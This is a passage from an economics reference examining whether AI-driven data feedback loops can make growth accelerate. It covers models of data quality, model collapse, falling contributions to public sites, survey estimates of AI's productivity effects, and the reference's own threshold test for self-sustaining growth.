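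Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will speed up mainly on easily checked tasks, including much of mathematics and programming. In their model, algorithmic progress can then accelerate while growth in the broad abilities that raise output does not. Suppose the feedback loops behind algorithmic progress add up to 1.2, so that it accelerates. If each 1% improvement in algorithms also lowers the elasticity of broad ability with respect to algorithms by 0.3%, the total for broad ability is 0.9, so it does not accelerate.

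They add that progress on checkable tasks may eventually spread to other work. The experiments on transfer between mathematics, programming and logic puzzles gave mixed results, and one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems improve other abilities less than some other material does. If the skills do spread, developers will need far less data from the economy.

### How AI use could make data less informative

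The economist Zhifeng Cai's *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) starts from the same forecasting problem as Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, in which producers try to match a target that changes over time. Each producer uses either a person or an AI system. The person and the AI system each have public information and a private observation, but the AI system also has the records of all past decisions.

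Both base their decisions on a weighted average of what they know, and more precise information gets more weight. The weights on their own observations are

person: γL/(γS + γL)

AI: γA/(γS + γA + γ),

where γS, γL and γA are the precisions of the public information, the person's observation and the AI's observation. The last term, γ, is the precision of a forecast based on past records, which Cai calls data quality.

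Only the decision-maker's own observation adds new information to the records, since everything else behind the decision is already recorded or public. The amount of information added is proportional to the square of the weight that the decision gives to that observation. Because γ appears only in the AI's formula, better records make the AI's decisions more accurate but less informative. For example, an adjuster who has just spoken to a vet about a new treatment might approve an unusual payment, and others can learn something about the treatment from that payment. An AI system that relies on past payments would mostly repeat them.

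More AI use lowers data quality if

γA/γL < (γS + γ)/γS.

This always holds when AI's observations are as good as people's, because the right-hand side is above 1. AI improves the records only if its observations are sufficiently better than people's.

If AI produces much better data than people, adoption can reinforce itself, because more AI use improves the data, which makes AI more attractive. There may be two stable outcomes, one with little AI and poor data and another with a lot of AI and good data. In an example inspired by AlphaGo, a 5% fall in the price of AI moves the economy from no adoption to full adoption. With the values listed in the paper, however, the condition above implies that AI lowers data quality once γ exceeds about 1, and γ starts above that in the simulation. The example also ends at a new steady level, so it is not explosive growth as defined in other models.

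If AI and human data are similar in quality, the economy settles into a single stable state. If AI data is much worse, adoption can cycle. When the data is good, more producers switch to AI, which makes the data worse, and some producers then return to human labour. Cycles require many producers to have similar labour costs, so that a small change in AI's accuracy makes many of them switch at once.

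To see which case applies to generative AI, Cai uses experiments in which each new image generator learned only from the previous one's pictures. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose by about 300% in one study, and by more than 400% and 700% in others. The model matches the smallest of these increases if AI's own observations are only 8% as precise as people's. When AI suddenly becomes cheap in this version of the model, its share of production rises to nearly 100% and then falls to about 75%.

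The table shows where data quality settles for fixed shares of AI production. It was calculated for this reference using the paper's parameter values.

| Share of production by AI | Data quality if AI's observations are 8% as precise | Data quality if they are equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 94 |
| 75% | 54 | 71 |
| 100% | 27 | 63 |

Even when AI's observations are as precise as people's, AI reduces data quality a good deal. This is partly because these calculations set γS to zero, which means people rely entirely on their own observations. An AI decision can then never add more information than a human one, however good the AI becomes, so the calibrated model can't produce self-reinforcing adoption.

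The model also includes records of decisions but not of their results. A real insurer can see whether an owner appealed, whether a customer renewed and whether a claim turned out to be fraudulent. These results are informative whether a person or an AI system made the decision. Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that production itself reveals something about the target, so in their model, replacing people with AI would not reduce the information from each sale.

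Cai acknowledges that the 8% figure may not apply everywhere. AI may contribute much more to searches through huge numbers of possibilities, such as new materials. Models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning may also be getting better at producing new information. One period in the paper's policy analysis represents about ten years. If periods are the same length in the analysis of falling adoption, the fall would take decades, and it would be hard to defend the assumption that AI's observations never improve during that time.

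### A second model of data quality

Chang, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Data Quality*, treat AI-made data as a cheap but error-prone substitute for data from real production. Their simplest version uses Jones and Tonetti's formula for output, with AI-made data as D, but a fraction e of product lines fail completely. Total output is then proportional to

(1 − e)^(σ/(σ−1)) × D^η × L,

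where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one product with another. If σ is 4 and η is 0.1, errors in 5% of product lines cost about 6.6% of output. The economy would need about twice as much AI-made data to make up for the loss.

In the fuller version, the error rate depends on the mix of AI-made data and real production data. Chang and colleagues find that competing firms use too little of both kinds. Cai instead finds that competing firms use too much AI, and recommends a tax. The results differ partly because Chang and colleagues model data as something firms produce on purpose, while Cai models it as a side effect of using AI.

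In the simplest version of the model, growth still depends on population growth, even with AI-made data. Workers generate the data, and existing data helps them generate more, but with diminishing returns. In the long run, the stock of data grows at a rate of n/(1 − ζ), where n is population growth and ζ measures how much existing data helps. If n is 1% and ζ is 0.5, the stock grows by 2% a year. The model fits commissioned data better than automated practice, where computers generate the attempts and the number of computers can grow much faster than the population.

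### Model collapse

Economists who worry about data quality draw on research into "model collapse", the decline in quality when AI systems train repeatedly on other AI systems' output. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues found that language models trained this way lost rare content and variety, and they called the resulting defects irreversible.

The strongest results against AI-made data come from experiments that replace the old data in every round, which developers have no reason to do. Suppose an insurer estimates the average price of a hip operation from 1,000 real invoices. It then generates 1,000 artificial invoices around that estimate, re-estimates the average from those alone, and repeats the process. Each round adds as much variance as the first estimate had, so the tenth estimate has ten times the variance of the first. If the insurer instead uses all the invoices so far, including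 the real ones, the kth estimate adds only 1/k² as much. The tenth estimate then has 1.55 times the variance of the first, and the variance stays below 1.65 times however many rounds follow.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding AI output to real data, instead of replacing the real data with it, prevented collapse in their experiments with language models and other generative models.

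Keeping the real data makes artificial data less harmful but doesn't make it useful. In the example, the insurer would still have done better with the 1,000 real invoices alone. To gain from artificial data, it needs a source of information that its system lacks, such as a grader that has the right answers. Model collapse is a danger for developers who collect AI-written text without checking it, but it gives little reason to expect the same harm from practice on problems with reliable graders.

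### Falling contributions to public sites

AI use can also reduce the flow of human data. Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Weekly contributions to it fell by 16% after ChatGPT appeared, according to a study by Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) summarised in *Generative AI and Data Quality*. The estimate covers only the early months of widespread chatbot use, so the present effect could be very different.

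Such a fall changes the total stock slowly. If a site had collected ten years of posts at a steady rate, and contributions then dropped by 16% for five years, its archive would end up about 5% smaller than without the drop. The loss matters more for new subjects, such as a programming tool released in 2026, because an archive from 2022 contains nothing about them.

Some of the lost data still exists in private records. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the chatbot's company has a record of the exchange, and a follow-up message may show whether the answer worked. That company can learn from the exchange, as Cursor does from its users, but its competitors can't. The record also lacks the competing answers and votes that other programmers would have added on Stack Overflow.

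In programming, AI systems can make up for some of this loss by running code and checking the results. They have no similar way to replace the unusual cases that a vet stops posting on a public forum. Brooks and colleagues (2024) found a growing amount of AI-written material on Wikipedia, often of lower quality. A developer who collects it may mistake it for human work.

### Which jobs still need data from the economy

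The table applies these findings to five kinds of work. The last column is a judgement and not a measurement.

| Work | What can check an attempt | Need for new data from the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a computer-checkable proof | A program, line by line | Very low |
| Fixing a software bug | Tests, which may miss poor design | Low |
| Applying an insurance policy to a claim | Known answers to invented claims | Moderate, mainly for unusual cases |
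| Choosing a research question | Experts, and later results | High |
| Setting next year's premiums | Customers' choices and next year's claims | Very high |

AI-made data weakens the data loop most where AI is improving fastest. If nearly all of an AI system's useful practice comes from problems that a program can generate and check, a larger economy adds almost nothing. Setting insurance premiums is different because the right price depends on events that haven't happened yet. A simulation reflects what its builders believe about customers, so it can't show that owners have become less willing to pay for dental cover.

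Even for premiums, an insurer learns little if its AI system always charges nearly the same price. Where regulators allow it, the insurer could vary the premium at random for 2% of new customers and see how many accept. With 100,000 new customers a year, it would get 2,000 experimental results, or 2,200 if its business grew by 10%. It would lose some profit on badly chosen prices, but it would learn how customers respond to prices that neither its staff nor its AI system would normally offer.

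## Whether the complete loop speeds itself up

The complete loop requires more capable AI to raise economic output, and this is one of its least understood links. Cunningham and colleagues find "little direct evidence" on how much GDP rises when AI becomes more capable. Most of what economists know about this comes from asking firms.

### How much AI has raised output so far

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average productivity gain over those three years was 0.29%. Executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected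 2.3%.

These averages are rough because executives chose from five bands, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, however large. But the American and British executives in these surveys have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales a year ahead, which is a reason to take the 1.4% seriously.

A smaller American survey found larger gains. Its *AI Survey Appendix* reports that executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who ran the survey, caution in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. The gains seem to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. Some of that demand may have shifted from competitors, in which case it adds little to national output.

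National statistics don't settle the question. American nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2% a year, faster than in the 2010s, but notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also think the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI, though adoption explained little of the national change. But Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that Jason Furman and Erik Brynjolfsson now see an AI boost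 in the national figures.

AI can raise productivity a lot on particular tasks but only a little across the whole economy. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no clear effect on the whole economy. If AI raises productivity by 30% in work that accounts for 5% of all costs, productivity across the economy rises by only about 1.5%.

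Forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will improve, and by how much. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and another of 1.5 percentage points every year. The two use different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts made with the same formula and finds very different results because the inputs differ. According to the bank BMO, Anthropic cut its estimate in early 2026 from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2.

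Some benefits of AI may never appear in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found people value chatbots at far more than AI companies earn from them. A free conversation can still produce training data, so this part of the data loop can run without any increase in measured output.

### A test for the whole loop

The following test is this reference's own. It adds data to the textbook formula for output:

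output = constant × D^e × K^a × L^(1−a).

D is the stock of data, K the stock of capital and L a fixed number of workers. The exponent e, the elasticity of output to data, combines the effect of data on AI with the effect of AI on output. The exponent a is the elasticity of output to capital, which equals the capital share if markets are competitive. Suppose the economy invests a constant fraction of output, its capture rate is constant, and neither stock loses value over time.

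If both stocks double, output rises by a factor of 2^(e+a), and so do the yearly additions to each stock. The sum e + a is therefore the combined strength of the data and capital loops, and growth can keep accelerating by itself only if

e + a > 1.

At a capital share of 0.4, the loop speeds itself up only if e exceeds 0.6. Doubling the data, with no more machines or workers, would then have to raise output by more than 52%.

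Data might instead make capital more productive, as Farboodi and colleagues assume. Capital then contributes (D^η × K)^a, where η is the elasticity of its productivity to data. This makes e equal to η × a, and the condition becomes

a × (1 + η) > 1.

If η is 0.2, the capital share has to exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At today's share of roughly 0.4, the sum is only 0.48.

### How large e might be

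Nobody has measured e for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's range of 0.03 to 0.10 is a modelling choice, and so is the η of 0.2, which gives an e of 0.08 at today's capital share. The elasticity of 0.04 from web search is for clicks rather than output.

The growth of language models' training sets allows a rough check on e. These sets have grown 3.7-fold a year. If e were 0.6 for this kind of data, the extra data alone would have more than doubled output every year. An e of 0.1 would have added 14% a year, and even 0.03 would have added 4%, nearly twice the growth in American productivity.

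The table turns the calculation round. It shows what e would be if data deserved all the credit for AI's effect on productivity.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Gain per year | Implied e |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, past three years | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, next three years | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| Anthropic's revised estimate | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 0.008 to 0.009 |
| *AI Survey Appendix*, 2025 | 1.8% | 0.014 |
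| *AI Survey Appendix*, expected for 2026 | 3.0% | 0.023 |

Algorithms and computing power also improved, so the contribution of data is smaller than the table implies. But firms may take years to benefit fully from the models they already have. Even if the gain from three years of AI progress eventually reached thirty times what executives told Yotzov and colleagues, the implied e would be only about 0.02.

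A more serious problem is that most of the new training data was general text, and records of particular jobs could be worth far more. The value of e could also rise as AI takes over more work. Plausible values of e for today's economy therefore range from under 0.001 to about 0.1, but even the highest is only a sixth of what acceleration requires.

### Why the models disagree less than they seem to

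The test shows that the main models would give similar answers for an economy in which people still do much of the work.

| Economy | a | e | e + a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti's model, which has no capital | 0 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| The same values of e with today's capital share | 0.4 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Data improves capital (η = 0.2), today's capital share | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
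| The same, with most work automated | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| The same, with all work automated | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The explosive result of Farboodi and colleagues comes from the last row, where labour no longer limits output. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's forecasting model, e falls towards zero, so with their α of 0.4 the sum falls towards 0.4. Whether data's value has a ceiling is disputed, but the answer doesn't determine whether growth accelerates unless the economy is already close to full automation.

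The 83% threshold refers to capital's share of income, which can differ greatly from the share of tasks that machines do. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and one unit of capital can do the work of one person on those tasks. Under a formula in Trammell and Korinek, capital then earns 90% of income when there are 9 units of capital per worker, but only 45% when there are 100, because machine work has become cheap while the remaining human work is scarce.

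If η is 0.2, the sum e + a falls from 1.08 to 0.54 between those two points. The economy would speed up and then slow down, even though no automated task returned to humans. To keep accelerating, it would have to automate the remaining tasks fast enough to keep human work from becoming the bottleneck.

Land and other natural resources matter less, but they could still determine whether growth accelerates by itself. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if resources earn 5% of income, full automation would raise the capital share from 33% to 95%. Growth would then accelerate by itself only if η exceeded about 0.05, so an η of 0.2 would be more than enough, but 0.04 would be slightly too low.

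### How much the loop adds below the threshold

Below the threshold, data still amplifies growth from other causes. If those causes add x per cent to output each year, long-run growth is

x / (1 − a − e).

Trammell and Korinek use the same formula for capital alone. If a is 0.4 and x is 1.8%, growth without data is 3.0%. An e of 0.03 raises growth to about 3.16%, and an e of 0.1 raises it to 3.6%. After fifty years, output would be 8% larger than without data in the first case and 34% larger in the second.

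If an economy grows by 3%, that figure already includes whatever data contributes. If e has been 0.1, growth would have been only 2.5% without the loop, and it will not rise above 3% just because firms keep using data as before. AI increases growth through the loop only if it makes data more useful, which raises e, or leads firms to record more of it.

The same e raises growth more in a more automated economy. At a capital share of 0.8, an e of 0.1 would double the growth rate, because it halves the denominator from 0.2 to 0.1.

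Automated research would also lower the threshold. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for accelerating growth when machines can replace researchers but not other workers. With data added, which is an extension made for this reference, it becomes

r / (1 − a − e) > 1,

where r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for the whole economy. At a capital share of 0.4, e would then have to exceed 0.27 instead of 0.6. They also cite an estimate of 3/5, which allows for the falling average ability of researchers as more people join the profession. At that value, research and capital reach the threshold without any help, so even a tiny e would push the economy past it.

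### Delays around the loop

Firms are adopting AI quickly but using it little. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms in four countries. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, but executives in the four countries used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm may also have to reorganise work before AI saves much time.

Retraining can take hours, as at Cursor, or months, but the slowest step is usually the growth of the data stock. Suppose AI suddenly made an economy's records useful, raising e from 0 to 0.1 in the example above. Apart from any one-off jump in output, growth would rise at once from 3.0% to 3.3%. If neither data nor capital lost value over time, growth would then take about 44 years to get halfway from 3.3% to 3.6%. It would take less time if data aged and capital wore out, because the stocks would depend more on recent output.

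If data always took five years to become useful, long-run growth would still be 3.6%, but output would be about 3.5% lower at every date.

Above the threshold, even a short fixed delay rules out explosive growth in the strict sense, where output becomes infinite on a particular date. If new data takes at least a month to affect production, output over the next month depends on data that already exists, so it stays finite, and the same is true of every later month. Growth could still accelerate without limit. The finite-time explosion that Farboodi and colleagues derive requires new data to be useful immediately.

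### What would run short first

For most firms, human work probably limits the gains from AI before data does. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how strong this limit can be in research. In the model, a 1% improvement in AI speeds up progress by a percentage equal to machines' share of research spending, and that share falls as AI improves.

Suppose machines do half of all research tasks at the same cost as people, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). If the machines become 100 times as productive, research progresses only 3.3 times as fast under Jones's formula. A further 1% improvement in the machines then speeds up progress by only 0.09%, compared with 0.5% at the start. Even infinitely productive machines would only quadruple the pace, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

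However, a shortage of data may itself be one reason people still have to do so much of the work. Firms may gain little from AI because it lacks examples of their work or because they haven't reorganised, but the survey by Yotzov and colleagues can't show how often each is the reason.

AI developers face physical shortages as well. Carollo and colleagues report that the data centre boom has raised the price of memory chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers could also run out of money. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information processing equipment at just under 2% of American GDP in 2024. If that spending tripled every year, it would exceed GDP in less than four years. Long before then, developers would have to rely on better chips and algorithms, or wait for the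 economy to grow.

### One company or one industry

A single company can pass the threshold much more easily than a country. It can hire workers from other firms, so a fixed labour force doesn't hold it back. Its main limit is the number of customers it can attract without cutting its price too much.

A simple version of the test, again this reference's own, assumes that a company spends a constant share of its revenue on workers and equipment. If the company doubles both its data and its spending, its output more than doubles. Its growth accelerates if the extra data cuts costs faster than expansion cuts the price, which happens when e is larger than the percentage by which the price must fall for the company to sell 1% more.

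A small pet insurer might attract 1% more customers by lowering its premium by 0.05%, since many owners will switch for a slightly better offer. An e of 0.1 would then be enough for acceleration. As the insurer grew, it would run out of rivals' customers and have to offer larger discounts. If the price across the whole industry fell by 0.93% for every 1% increase in output, the response that Farboodi and Veldkamp assume, e would have to exceed 0.93.

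An AI lab can postpone this limit by spending investors' money, but investors will eventually expect customers to pay.
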